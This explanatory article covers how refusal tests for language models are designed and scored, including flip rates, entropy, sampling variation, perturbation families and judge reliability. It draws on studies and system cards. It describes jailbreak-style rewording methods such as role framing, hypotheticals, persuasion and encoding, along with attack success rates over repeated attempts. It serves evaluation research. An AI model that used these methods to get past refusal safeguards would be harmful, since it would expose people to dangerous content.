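# Refusal flip rates and the entropy of refusal decisions as safety measures for language models

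## What refusal tests score, and why one answer is not enough

The flip rate and the entropy of refusal decisions measure how consistently a large language model refuses harmful requests. To calculate them, a tester sends each request many times, unchanged or reworded, and records the outcome of each run. The flip rate is the share of those runs in which the model at least partly answers a request it had refused before. Entropy measures how mixed the outcomes are. It is zero when every run ends the same way and rises as the outcomes spread more evenly. Researchers proposed both measures because the usual refusal test takes only one answer per request, and the model might respond differently in another run.

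### How a refusal test works

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware. A refusal is an answer that declines the request and gives nothing of substance towards it. An answer can open with an apology and still help, so Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, uses a separate label, partial compliance, for answers that decline but give some of the requested content. Full compliance is an answer that gives what the user asked for.

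Current models still give answers that fall between refusal and compliance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes answers that refused the explicit request but then gave closely related practical detail. Many of them discouraged drug use. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders still counted them as failures, and a more lenient grader would have reported a higher score for the same answers.

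In the simplest refusal test, the tester sends a model a few hundred harmful prompts, once each. A judge, either a person or a second model, marks each answer pass or fail, and the share of passes is the refusal rate. A model that refused everything would get full marks, so testers usually add harmless requests and check that the model answers them. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

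A score of 95% means that a particular judge classed 95 of every 100 answers as refusals, on a particular set of prompts and with particular settings. It does not show which prompts failed, whether the same ones would fail again, or whether the model would still refuse the others if they were reworded. It also does not mean that one harmful request in twenty succeeds in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

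The same model can score very differently under different settings. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful prompts. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to the start of every conversation, the rate was 99.53%, cutting the failure rate by a factor of about eleven.

### Why the same request can get different answers

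A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score, z, for every token it could write next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token by lot. The temperature, T, is the setting that controls how far the draw may stray from the favourite:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model can begin its answer in only two ways, and at temperature 1 it opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the share of refusals rises to about 99%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 75%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model opens with a refusal every time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early random choice can determine whether the whole answer refuses or complies. In models that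 write out their reasoning before they answer, that choice can also occur in the reasoning.

The random seed is the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws. The same seed, temperature and prompt should produce the same answer, but sometimes they don't, even at temperature 0, because graphics processors can round sums slightly differently from one run to the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures with five seeds each. Across those 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The models tested have 7 to 12 billion parameters and are far from the frontier of 2026, so the percentages may not carry over to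 larger systems, although the sampling mechanism is the same.

Running the whole test at temperature 0 measures a setting that users may never use. In the invented case above, the tester would record a refusal every time, even though sampling led to the other outcome for one user in ten. Testers also can't always choose the temperature. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a secondary roundup, Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests to Claude Fable 5.2, so an outside tester of that model has to accept whatever sampling is applied.

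Wording is the other source of variation, and it can change an answer even without randomness. Heverin reviews research in which changing punctuation or layout, or swapping one word for a near-synonym, was enough to change a model's answer. Most of that work measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so refusals need to be tested separately. A test with a single fixed wording per request cannot show whether they are as sensitive.

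Heverin treats refusal as a "local decision boundary". If every possible prompt is a point, with similar prompts close together, the boundary separates the region where the model refuses from the region where it answers. The model refuses a request deep inside the refusal region however the user phrases it, but a small change of phrasing can move a request near the boundary to the other side. OpenAI uses the similar term "refusal boundary" for the range of requests that Astra refuses, and has trained the model to widen that range for users whom it flags as potentially high risk.

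The refusal boundary is a metaphor, and nobody has measured such a surface. Prompts have no agreed coordinates, and there is no accepted way to measure how far a rewording is from the original. An experiment yields only a list of outcomes for a few prompts that the tester chose. Sampling adds more uncertainty, since a prompt close to the boundary can be refused in one run and answered in the next. When a researcher writes that a request is near the boundary, the evidence is that some of its runs or rewordings ended differently from the rest.

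### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models are tested on the same 100 harmful prompts. Model A has a 5% chance of answering each prompt every time it is asked. Model B always refuses 95 of the prompts and always answers the other five. In one pass through the list, Model B fails exactly five times, while Model A fails five times on average and between three and seven times on most passes. Both have a long-run refusal rate of 95%, so a pass-fail average cannot distinguish them.

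Running each prompt repeatedly can distinguish the two models. The share of prompts that fail at least once grows quickly for Model A (the expected share is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n runs of each prompt) and stays the same for Model B.

| Runs of each prompt | Model A: prompts with at least one failure | Model B: prompts with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 | 5 |
| 5 | about 23 | 5 |
| 20 | about 64 | 5 |
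| 60 | about 95 | 5 |

Models A and B need different fixes. Model B's developer can list the five requests and work on those. Model A has no such list, and a user who keeps retrying will eventually get an answer to any request in the test. The flip rate and entropy distinguish the two models only if the tester calculates them separately for each prompt, because pooling all the runs hides the difference again.

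Real models seem to fall between Model A and Model B. In the study that introduced the entropy measure, GPT-4o (since superseded) refused 95.63% of reworded prompts, but for 27.7% of the original requests, it failed to refuse at least one of the 25 rewordings. With the same average refusal rate, Model A would have failed at least once on about two-thirds of the requests, and Model B on fewer than 5%.

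Which of the invented models is more dangerous depends on what the five requests are, whether users can retry unnoticed, and what other safeguards the system has. A refusal test covers only part of the residual risk, which is the harm to expect from a deployed system after its safeguards have been applied. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran the refusal tests in their September system cards without the extra protections of their live products, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but tests open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) locally and without safety classifiers. Scores from these different set-ups are not directly comparable.

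### What developers and benchmarks report in 2026

Some refusal tests now score more than one answer per prompt. Developers generally still report results for plain harmful requests as a single percentage, often with a range, and count repeated attempts when they simulate an attacker.

Anthropic's main figure is of the first kind. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes single-turn tests as "assessing a single response from the model to a user query". The card for Fable 5.1 (since superseded by a newer model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)) reports that the response did not help with the harm for 94.67% of prompts, ± 0.73 percentage points, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. That range helps in judging whether the average would move if the test were repeated, but it doesn't show whether the failures are spread thinly or concentrated.

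The text of the cards is better evidence. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below the earlier Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, gives the same subject as the main reason for a slightly lower score. This pattern looks more like Model B than Model A, although each of the many prompts in a subject area could still be unstable.

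OpenAI uses different methods within one card. For Astra, it reports a safe completion rate on difficult conversations drawn from real use. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training, it reports the refusal rate on a fixed set with 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts in that set come from an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. In another test, the attacker can adapt over several turns and try again, and Astra passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is much stricter than an average, and it becomes stricter as n grows.

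Repeated attempts are also common in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that an attacker has an 83.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 7.1% chance against its successor, Haiku 5.5. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* relays similar figures from the security company Gray Swan, which tests models from many developers. The chance of a compromise across 15 attacks ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These figures can't stand in for refusal rates, because they measure whether a model resists hidden instructions rather than whether it refuses a user.

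The success rate of a single attack attempt is a poor guide to the success rate over many. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts, close to the reported figure, but over 99% with a hundred, far above it. A likely explanation is that the attacks succeeded easily on some targets and almost never on others.

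Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper of 13 November in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how models behave in real situations, and asks for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. This criticism is about the length of the test conversation, and a tester could address it by using longer conversations while still running each one only once.

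Anthropic already repeats each request when it tests refusals of harmful coding requests. It ran 61 such requests 10 times each on Haiku 5.5 and reports on the Transparency Hub that the model refused 84.3% on average. A model could get that average by complying with the same nine or ten requests on every run, or by having a roughly one in six chance of complying with any of the 61 on each run.

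## Choosing the base prompts and the rewordings

The flip rate and the entropy describe a model's answers to one particular set of prompts, so they depend on which harmful requests the tester starts from and how the tester rewords them. The rewordings must not change what the requests ask for. The study that introduced the entropy measure, which Heverin posted as a preprint in January 2026, is a useful example because its design is simple and other testers could easily repeat its weaknesses.

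### An experiment with 25 versions of each request

Heverin started from a set of base prompts, the original requests that a tester rewords. Some asked for ransomware text, such as the note that demands payment from a victim. Others asked for the code of a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) or for other malware. The study measures refusals even though the paper's title refers to prompt injection, because these prompts were requests for harmful material, not instructions hidden in a document. Heverin checked by hand that the model refused each prompt before adding it to the set. There were 66 base prompts for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o, two OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones.

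The next step was to make 25 perturbations of each base prompt. A perturbation is a change to a prompt's wording or framing that is meant to keep its intent, and a perturbation family is a group of perturbations of one kind. Heverin used five families:

- Role framing gives the model a role, such as researcher or analyst.
- Magnitude scaling changes the scope of the request or the amount of detail it asks for.
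- Constraint insertion adds limits, for example by asking for a high-level or non-operational description.
- Conditional framing puts the request inside a hypothetical.
- Abstraction pressure moves the request away from procedures and towards concepts.

None of the perturbations used the model's earlier answers. An attacker who adapts to each refusal would probably succeed more often, so the results are weak evidence about determined misuse. They better reflect how the model responds when different people phrase the same request differently.

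Heverin sent each perturbed prompt to the model once, for a total of 1,625 runs on GPT-4o and 1,650 on GPT-4.1, one of which came back blank. Heverin then sorted the answers by hand into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and counted both partial and full compliance as flips. The paper has a single author and does not state how many people sorted the answers or how often they agreed.

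| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompts | 65 | 66 |
| Runs with an answer | 1,625 | 1,649 |
| Refusal | 95.63% | 94.72% |
| Partial compliance | 0.98% | 1.70% |
| Full compliance | 3.38% | 3.58% |
| Flipped-prompt share | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Flip rate, ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Flip rate, keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Flip rate, other or mixed requests | 4.4% | 5.1% |
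| Flip rate, malware code | 0% | 0% |
| Effect of perturbation family (Cramér's V) | 0.079 | 0.088 |

The flipped-prompt share is the share of base prompts with at least one flip among their runs. Most of the flips were full compliance, not refusals that accidentally revealed a detail. The two models fully complied about equally often, and most of the gap between them came from partial compliance.

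### What the request is for, and how it is worded

Heverin concludes that the type of request predicts a flip better than the perturbation family does. Both models' refusals flipped most often on ransomware text and never on malware code, and the types ranked in the same order for both. One explanation is that developers train models heavily against writing malicious code, while a threatening note looks much like ordinary text. The data can't confirm this, because the study did not examine how the models reach their decisions.

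The paper doesn't give the number of base prompts of each type, and the comparison depends on it. Flip rates of 16.0% and 24.0% equal 4 and 6 flips in 25 runs, so a single ransomware prompt could have produced both, though larger numbers of prompts would also fit. The group of other or mixed requests probably held most of the prompts, since its flip rates are close to the overall rates of 4.37% and 5.28%. The abstract says that textual requests had flip rates above 20%, but this is true of only one type on one model.

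Heverin tested whether a few fragile prompts produced the pattern, using a regression that treats all the runs of one base prompt as a group, and reports that the differences between types remained. This is the right kind of check, but if a type has only one or two prompts, no regression can separate the effect of the type from the peculiarities of those prompts. The zero for malware code is open to the same doubt, and would be much stronger evidence if it came from twenty prompts than from two.

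The types are also rough. Heverin assigned them by keyword and acknowledges that a more systematic scheme would be better. A prompt that mentions ransomware, for example, may ask for a ransom note, code, or both. When a type has few prompts, reassigning one could change the type's flip rate a lot.

The evidence that wording matters little is weaker than it looks. The statistic behind it, Cramér's V, runs from 0, when every family has the same mix of outcomes, to 1, when the family fully determines the outcome:

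V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the family made no difference, n is the number of runs, and k is the smaller of the number of families and the number of outcomes. For GPT-4o, χ² was 20.48, n was 1,625 and k was 3, which gives V = √(20.48 / 3,250) = 0.079. Heverin describes this as a statistically significant but modest effect.

But V can't come near 1 when almost all runs end the same way. With a flip rate of 4.37%, it would reach only about 0.3 even if a single family accounted for every flip. If each family supplied five of the 25 versions, a V of 0.079 would be compatible with a flip rate of about 2% in one family and 8% in another. A tester would want to know about a fourfold difference, so reporting each family's flip rate is better than relying on V.

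An older and larger test, *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), found big effects of wording, including on a version of GPT-4o. It used 440 unsafe requests and reworded each in 20 ways. GPT-4o answered 30% of the requests in their original form. Misspellings raised that share by 5 percentage points, while persuasion techniques raised it by 52 to 65 points. Two of the four ways of encoding the text lowered it, one by 20 points and the other by 30. Xie and colleagues attribute such drops mostly to models misunderstanding the encoded request and producing nonsense, which their scoring counted as refusal. A family of rewordings can therefore have a low flip rate because it confuses the model, so the tester should read some of the answers before concluding that the model is cautious.

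The two studies don't contradict each other. None of Heverin's five perturbation families is designed to persuade the model, and some reduce what the base prompt requests. The modest effect was measured only with those five families on two old models. Different families could have given a very different flip rate on the same base prompts, so a flip rate means little unless the tester also reports the kinds of perturbation used.

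The type of request also mattered in *SORRY-Bench*. On average, the 56 models answered only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children, while most models readily gave legal advice. These models are old by 2026 standards and the rates will have changed, but there is still reason to keep types apart, because an average over types depends on how many prompts of each type the tester included. Xie and colleagues found that, across ten earlier datasets, self-harm had only about a third as many prompts as the most common subjects, such as fraud.

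Testers should stratify base prompts by type of request as well as by wording. They can fix the types first, write the same number of base prompts for each, and reword every base prompt using every family of rewordings. Heverin's design does the last of these, which is a strength because comparisons between families then use the same requests, so an unusually easy or hard request can't favour one family. Xie and colleagues had ten prompts for each of 44 types. With ten, a reader can see whether a type's high flip rate comes from one odd prompt or from most of them.

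They also defined the types more carefully. A model first sorted the prompts from the older datasets into a draft list of types. Four of the authors then read every prompt that didn't fit and revised the list until they all agreed it was complete. A smaller team can get much of the benefit by assigning each prompt a type when writing it and having a second person label the prompts independently, before either has seen any answers.

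Full stratification takes many runs. With 440 base prompts and 20 rewordings of each, running every version just once takes 9,240 runs per model, and Xie and colleagues were able to try the rewordings on only eight of their 56 models. A tester who can do fewer runs would do better to cut the number of types than the number of prompts in each. Fifty prompts can support a comparison between types if there are ten from each of five types, but not if every prompt is of a different type.

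### Selecting prompts that the model refused once

Heverin requires the model to refuse a base prompt first, which makes a flip easy to define but selects prompts on a noisy outcome. Larsen found variation between runs, so one refusal doesn't show that the model normally refuses.

Suppose a tester has 100 candidate prompts. The model always refuses 80 of them and refuses each of the other 20 half the time. The tester runs every prompt once and keeps the ones the model refuses, which will be the 80 stable prompts and, on average, 10 of the unstable ones. If the tester sends these 90 prompts again unchanged, the model will answer about five of them. That is a flip rate of 5.6%, slightly above the 5.28% that Heverin found for GPT-4.1 after rewording.

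Rewording might account for all of Heverin's flips, or for hardly any. The paper describes the base prompts as ones that reliably trigger refusals, but it doesn't report the temperature or how many refusals each prompt needed to qualify. The study also had no control in which the model received the unchanged prompts repeatedly. The high flip rate for ransomware text doesn't show whether rewording or random sampling caused the flips, since a request near the refusal boundary would flip often in either case.

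Stricter screening would reduce the problem. If the tester in the example had required five refusals in a row, fewer than one of the 20 unstable prompts would have passed on average, and the flip rate without rewording would have fallen to about 0.4%. But the test would then leave out the requests on which the model is most likely to fail in use, so a low flip rate may be accurate for the prompts tested and still be a poor guide to safety.

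Screening also makes it harder to compare models. If one model refuses 99 of 100 candidates and another refuses 60, the first is then tested on 99 prompts and the second on only the 60 it handles best, so the two could have the same flip rate. Heverin's two sets were almost the same size, so the problem was probably small there. It would be serious when comparing a cautious model with a permissive one.

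A better approach is to choose the base prompts by what they ask for, before looking at any model's answers, and to run all of them on every model. The tester can still calculate a flip rate for the prompts a model refused at first, as long as the report also gives the number it answered straight away.

### Covering more than one level of harm

A tester who doesn't screen prompts by refusal needs another way to include requests near the boundary. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, spread 300 base prompts over ten topics and five levels of harm, from plainly safe educational questions to plainly harmful requests. Gondil sent each prompt, in its original wording and in two paraphrases, to Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have overtaken all four. The study mainly tested whether models can predict their own refusals, but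 its results also help with choosing prompts.

Level 3 was supposed to be the borderline, but the refusal rate there was 0.3%. At level 4, which Gondil had labelled "likely harmful", it was 57%. The tester's idea of a borderline request was therefore off by about a level, and a set of level 3 prompts would have shown almost nothing about where refusals begin. A small pilot run would reveal such a mismatch. Testers should use the pilot to adjust the mix of levels rather than to pick individual prompts, since picking prompts would bring back the selection problem.

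Gondil then grouped the requests by the share of their versions that the model refused, which is sounder than relying on one refusal. Gondil found 75 requests with mixed outcomes for GPT-5.2, against 32 to 38 for the Claude models. Three versions per request are too few for finer conclusions, such as Gondil's inference that models are rarely truly undecided. Gondil bases this on finding almost no requests with a refusal share between 40% and 60%, but three versions can only give a share of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the design largely explains the gap.

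When the base prompts span a range of harm levels, refusal is not the right response to all of them. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding most requests that a model could answer safely. For instance, they excluded a question about why humanity should not be eliminated, because a model can respond by explaining the value of human life. In a refusal test, that good answer would count as a failure. A tester who wants several harm levels should decide in advance at which levels an answer counts as a flip, and use the others to look for false refusals (refusals of harmless requests).

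### Keeping the intent fixed

A flip counts against a model only if the perturbed prompt still asks for the harmful thing. Heverin intended the families to change a request's phrasing but not its purpose. That seems true of role framing and mostly true of conditional framing, but it is hard to accept for constraint insertion and abstraction pressure. Asking for a high-level, non-operational account of how some malware works is different from asking for its code, and a computer security textbook might contain such an account. A model that refuses to write the code but gives the account may be doing what its developer wants, yet the change could count as a flip.

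Other tests deliberately distinguish explaining from assisting. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts about the same event or institution. One prompt asks for a factual explanation, which the model should give, and the other asks it to advocate or persuade, which in that test it should refuse. A perturbation that turns one kind of prompt into the other changes the correct response, so it produces a new base prompt.

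Some of the flips in the softer families may still have been the leaks that Heverin's study was looking for. The study counted an answer as partial compliance only if it gave meaningful information about the harmful material, and even an explanation or a summary can give an attacker part of what they need. Someone would need to read the prompts and answers to tell how many of the flips were leaks and how many were proper answers.

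One remedy is to judge every answer against the base prompt. *SORRY-Bench* had both human and automated judges decide whether an answer fulfilled the original request, whatever the reworded version had asked for. If a softened prompt draws out only a general description, that description usually won't help with the original aim, so the judge won't count it as fulfilling the request. This rule stops harmless answers to harmless rewordings from counting as flips, but it can hide cases in which the model fully helps with a lesser request that is still harmful. The tester can also report the families of rewordings that ask for less separately from those that change only the framing.

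It also matters who writes the perturbations. Most testers would like to use a language model, and Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 for many of theirs. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) warns that a safety-trained model will refuse or distort the very prompts the test needs. Refusals leave gaps among the most harmful requests. Distortions are worse because the rewriting model may tone a request down unnoticed, and the model under test may then rightly answer the milder version.

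That paper prepared each perturbed version in advance and sent identical text to every model. It used machine translation where possible, because machine translation doesn't refuse, and an open-weight model where the request needed restructuring, then checked that the intent had survived. It flagged versions that failed an automatic quality check for human review instead of silently replacing them. Using fixed texts also means that a difference between two models can't come from the wording of the prompts.

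Automatic checks miss many faulty rewordings. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems respond with suitable support to messages that express distress indirectly. It isn't a refusal test, but it raised the same problem, because messages rewritten for different settings had to keep their original severity. The researchers tried 19 set-ups with single models and three that combined several, and kept only the three models that passed all their quality limits. According to the automated judge, these three got the severity wrong in 2% to 4% of cases. Two of the researchers then reviewed 270 of the finished rewrites and put the failure rate at 10.1%.

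The human figure is also uncertain. On the 90 rewrites that both reviewers read, their agreement on severity had a kappa of 0.315, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Tan and colleagues counted a shared rewrite as a failure if either reviewer objected, which raises the failure rate. Even so, the reviewers had the original in front of them and still often disagreed on whether a rewrite was equally serious. Testers should expect similar trouble with harmful requests.

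Errors of this size could overwhelm the measurement. If one perturbed prompt in ten had become harmless and the model properly answered half of those, those answers would add five percentage points to the flip rate, about as much as Heverin's whole result. Perturbations that instead make a request sound worse than the original would hide real flips.

Clear questions make the review more useful. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows annotators the original instruction and the perturbed one together, with every addition and deletion marked. They judge whether the new version preserves the original goal and whether it resembles something a real user might write. The original instructions in that benchmark are harmless tasks, but both questions suit a refusal test. The second also guards against perturbations so contrived that their flip rate has no bearing on ordinary use.

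It also helps to count doubtful cases as failures. In *No More, No Less* (2026), another study of agents, four researchers independently reviewed each altered task, and an answer of "unsure" counted as a failure, like "no". Of the 89 tasks, 60 needed at least one round of revision. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses paraphrases of harmless requests to look for contradictory refusals. These paraphrases need the same care, because a careless one can make an innocent question sound dangerous.

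Reviewers should finish checking the rewordings before the first run. Testers who have seen the answers will be tempted to reject rewordings that caused embarrassing flips, or to keep doubtful ones that support a point they want to make. Each rejected rewording needs a replacement so that every base prompt has the same number of runs. Otherwise, prompts with more accepted rewordings have more chances to flip, and the share of flipped prompts partly measures how many rewordings the reviewers accepted.

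## Labelling the answers and measuring variation on unchanged prompts

When a model refuses a base prompt and then answers a reworded version, the new wording may have caused the flip, but the model might also have answered the original if the tester had sent it again. To find out, the tester has to repeat the unchanged prompt and measure the share of runs in which the outcome flips, which is the baseline flip rate. The tester can attribute flips to wording only if rewording produces a higher flip rate than this baseline.

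Suppose 5% of reworded runs flip, and 4% of unchanged runs also flip. Rewording then accounts for about one percentage point, and the other four would have occurred anyway. Those four still matter to anyone worried about harmful answers, but they are not evidence that the model is sensitive to phrasing. Heverin's study did not rerun unchanged prompts as a control, so nobody can tell how many of its flips were caused by rewording.

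The label for an unchanged prompt can flip for three reasons. At any temperature above zero, sampling can lead the model to a different answer. The software that serves the model can also calculate slightly different token scores for the same text, which sometimes changes the answer even at temperature 0. And the judge can label two equivalent answers differently, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

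### Twenty runs of every prompt

Larsen measured all three kinds of variation together and partly separated them. The October 2026 version of the paper covers 876 openly harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Larsen sent them to Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B from Google. Each model received each prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with the same five random seeds at each temperature. Larsen gave the models no added instructions and cut their answers off at 512 tokens.

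This gave 20 answers per prompt for each model, and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, read each answer alongside the request and labelled it as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

Larsen summarises the 20 labels for a prompt with the Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of runs that fall in the prompt's most common outcome:

SSI = (runs with the most common outcome) / (all runs of the prompt)

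A prompt with 17 refusals, two partial compliances and one full compliance has an SSI of 17/20, or 0.85. The maximum is 1, when all the runs get the same label. With 20 runs and three labels, the minimum is 7/20, or 0.35. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, which means fewer than 16 of the 20 runs got the same label.

The SSI measures consistency rather than safety, so a model that fully answers a harmful request all 20 times gets a perfect score of 1 for that prompt. Unlike entropy, the index does not depend on how the remaining responses are split among the less common outcomes.

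| Model | Mean SSI | Prompts that changed label | Prompts with SSI below 0.8 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

Larsen's "flip rate" is the share of prompts that changed label, whereas the flip rate here is a share of runs. A prompt counts as changed if even one answer in 20 gets a different label, so Larsen's figures are much higher than a run-based rate would be. The average SSI across the four models was 0.946, which converts roughly to a run-based rate of 5.4%, the share of runs that ended differently from their prompt's most common outcome. By comparison, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once.

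On average, 7.8% of prompts changed label across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.0. Since the seed has no effect at temperature 0, the 7.8% must come from the serving software and the judge. Sampling probably causes most of the increase at temperature 1.0, but the judge may also contribute more, because more varied answers give it more borderline cases.

Different figures from a December 2025 version of this study are also in circulation. That version gave a mean SSI of 0.951 at temperature 0, compared with 0.977 in the current one, and named a different collection, BeaverTails, as the source of the prompts. Its abstract also reported closer agreement between judges than its results section did. Anyone citing the study should say which version they used.

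### Which models and requests were least stable

Gemma was the most stable model and also refused least. Qwen 3 refused most and was among the least stable. Larsen suggested in the earlier version that greater stability might mean less caution, but four models are too few to establish that, and Llama is a counterexample. It refused almost exactly as often as Gemma, yet 27.3% of its prompts changed label, compared with 18.4% of Gemma's.

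The cut-off of 0.8 is arbitrary, as Larsen acknowledges. At 0.9, the share of unstable prompts ranges from 9.1% for Gemma to 18.9% for Qwen 2.5. Gemma is the most stable at every cut-off Larsen tried, but the two Qwen models swap places between 0.75 and 0.8, so their order means little.

Requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books, were by far the least stable. One such prompt in the December version drew two refusals, 11 partial compliances and seven full compliances. These requests have an obvious partial answer, such as a summary or a few lines, which may be why the labels vary so much. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword, so some are probably miscategorised. The result is still a reason to report baselines by subject, since a few dozen copyright requests could raise the average for a test that is mainly about weapons or malware.

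Larsen also estimated the expected number of attempts a persistent user would need to get full compliance. The median was two across the 454 combinations of prompt and model in which at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. This means that in half of these combinations the model complied on at least half of its runs, so the figure mostly describes requests that the models answered often, although Larsen treats it as a danger even for prompts that a model usually refuses.

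### The judge as a measuring instrument

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) separately measures two ways a judge can be unreliable. Self-consistency is whether one judge gives the same verdict when the material changes in form but not in meaning, for example through translation. Cross-consistency is whether different judges agree. A judge with poor self-consistency records flips where the model's decision did not change. A judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict records few of these false flips, but it shifts the boundary between the labels and so changes which prompts seem unstable.

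To check agreement, Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. After excluding 35 answers without a valid label, 35,005 remained:

| Llama 70B's label | Claude: refusal | Claude: partial compliance | Claude: full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 27,933 | 1,580 | 940 |
| Partial compliance | 197 | 1,842 | 558 |
| Full compliance | 6 | 532 | 1,417 |

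The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers. That sounds high, but both labelled most answers as refusals, so they would often have agreed by luck. If each had handed out its labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have matched about 71% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

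The disagreements mostly ran in one direction. Of the answers Claude labelled as full compliance, Llama 70B had labelled 940, nearly a third, as refusals. The reverse happened six times. On the same answers, the refusal rate was 87.0% with Llama 70B as the judge and 80.4% with Claude. That gap is larger than the differences between Gemma, Llama and Qwen 2.5 in the table of models, so when two papers use different judges, a difference in their refusal rates may be due more to the judges than to the models.

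Larsen then recalculated the results using only the answers on which both judges agreed, and the share of prompts that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This 9.3-point drop cannot simply be attributed to judge error. Larsen points out that two judges can share a mistake, and that the answers they disagree about may be borderline because the model's behaviour really did vary. Dropping answers also leaves fewer runs per prompt, which gives fewer chances to see a change.

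A better way to isolate judge error is to compare the labels given to identical answers. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times for 154 prompts, but Claude assigned mixed labels to nine of them. For Llama 3.1, this happened with one prompt out of 643. Judge error therefore accounts for at least a ninth of the 81 prompts that changed label for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. The true share could be much higher, because this method can't detect judge error on prompts whose answers differed even slightly.

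Claude, the judge in this study, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same answer differently on different runs. Setting a judge's temperature to 0, where the provider allows it, should remove some of this noise. A tester can also label each distinct answer only once and copy the label to any exact duplicates.

#### Why more runs magnify the judge's mistakes

If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as compliance, it adds about one percentage point to the flip rate of a model that always refuses. The effect on the flipped-prompt share is far greater, because a single mistake marks a prompt as flipped. If the mistakes are independent, 22% of prompts will have at least one false flip after 25 runs, and 63% after 100.

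Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter when each prompt is run many times. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a model several generations old, 100 times each with the same wording. A request counted as a failure if the judge marked any of its 100 answers as one. The failure rate was 100% with a program that looked for stock refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a language model given written scoring instructions, and about 42% with manual reading.

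The phrase-matching program failed because it counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success for the user, even when the answer was incoherent or off the subject. But repeating the requests also exposed real failures. When the researchers took only one answer per unchanged request, all three automatic judges gave Llama 2 a failure rate of zero.

#### Checking a judge before using it

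Testers can check a judge on answers whose correct labels they already know. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, did this with a judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks. It labelled 61% to 70% of answers to plain, harmless requests as successful jailbreaks, even though those requests contained no attack, so they reported refusal rates instead.

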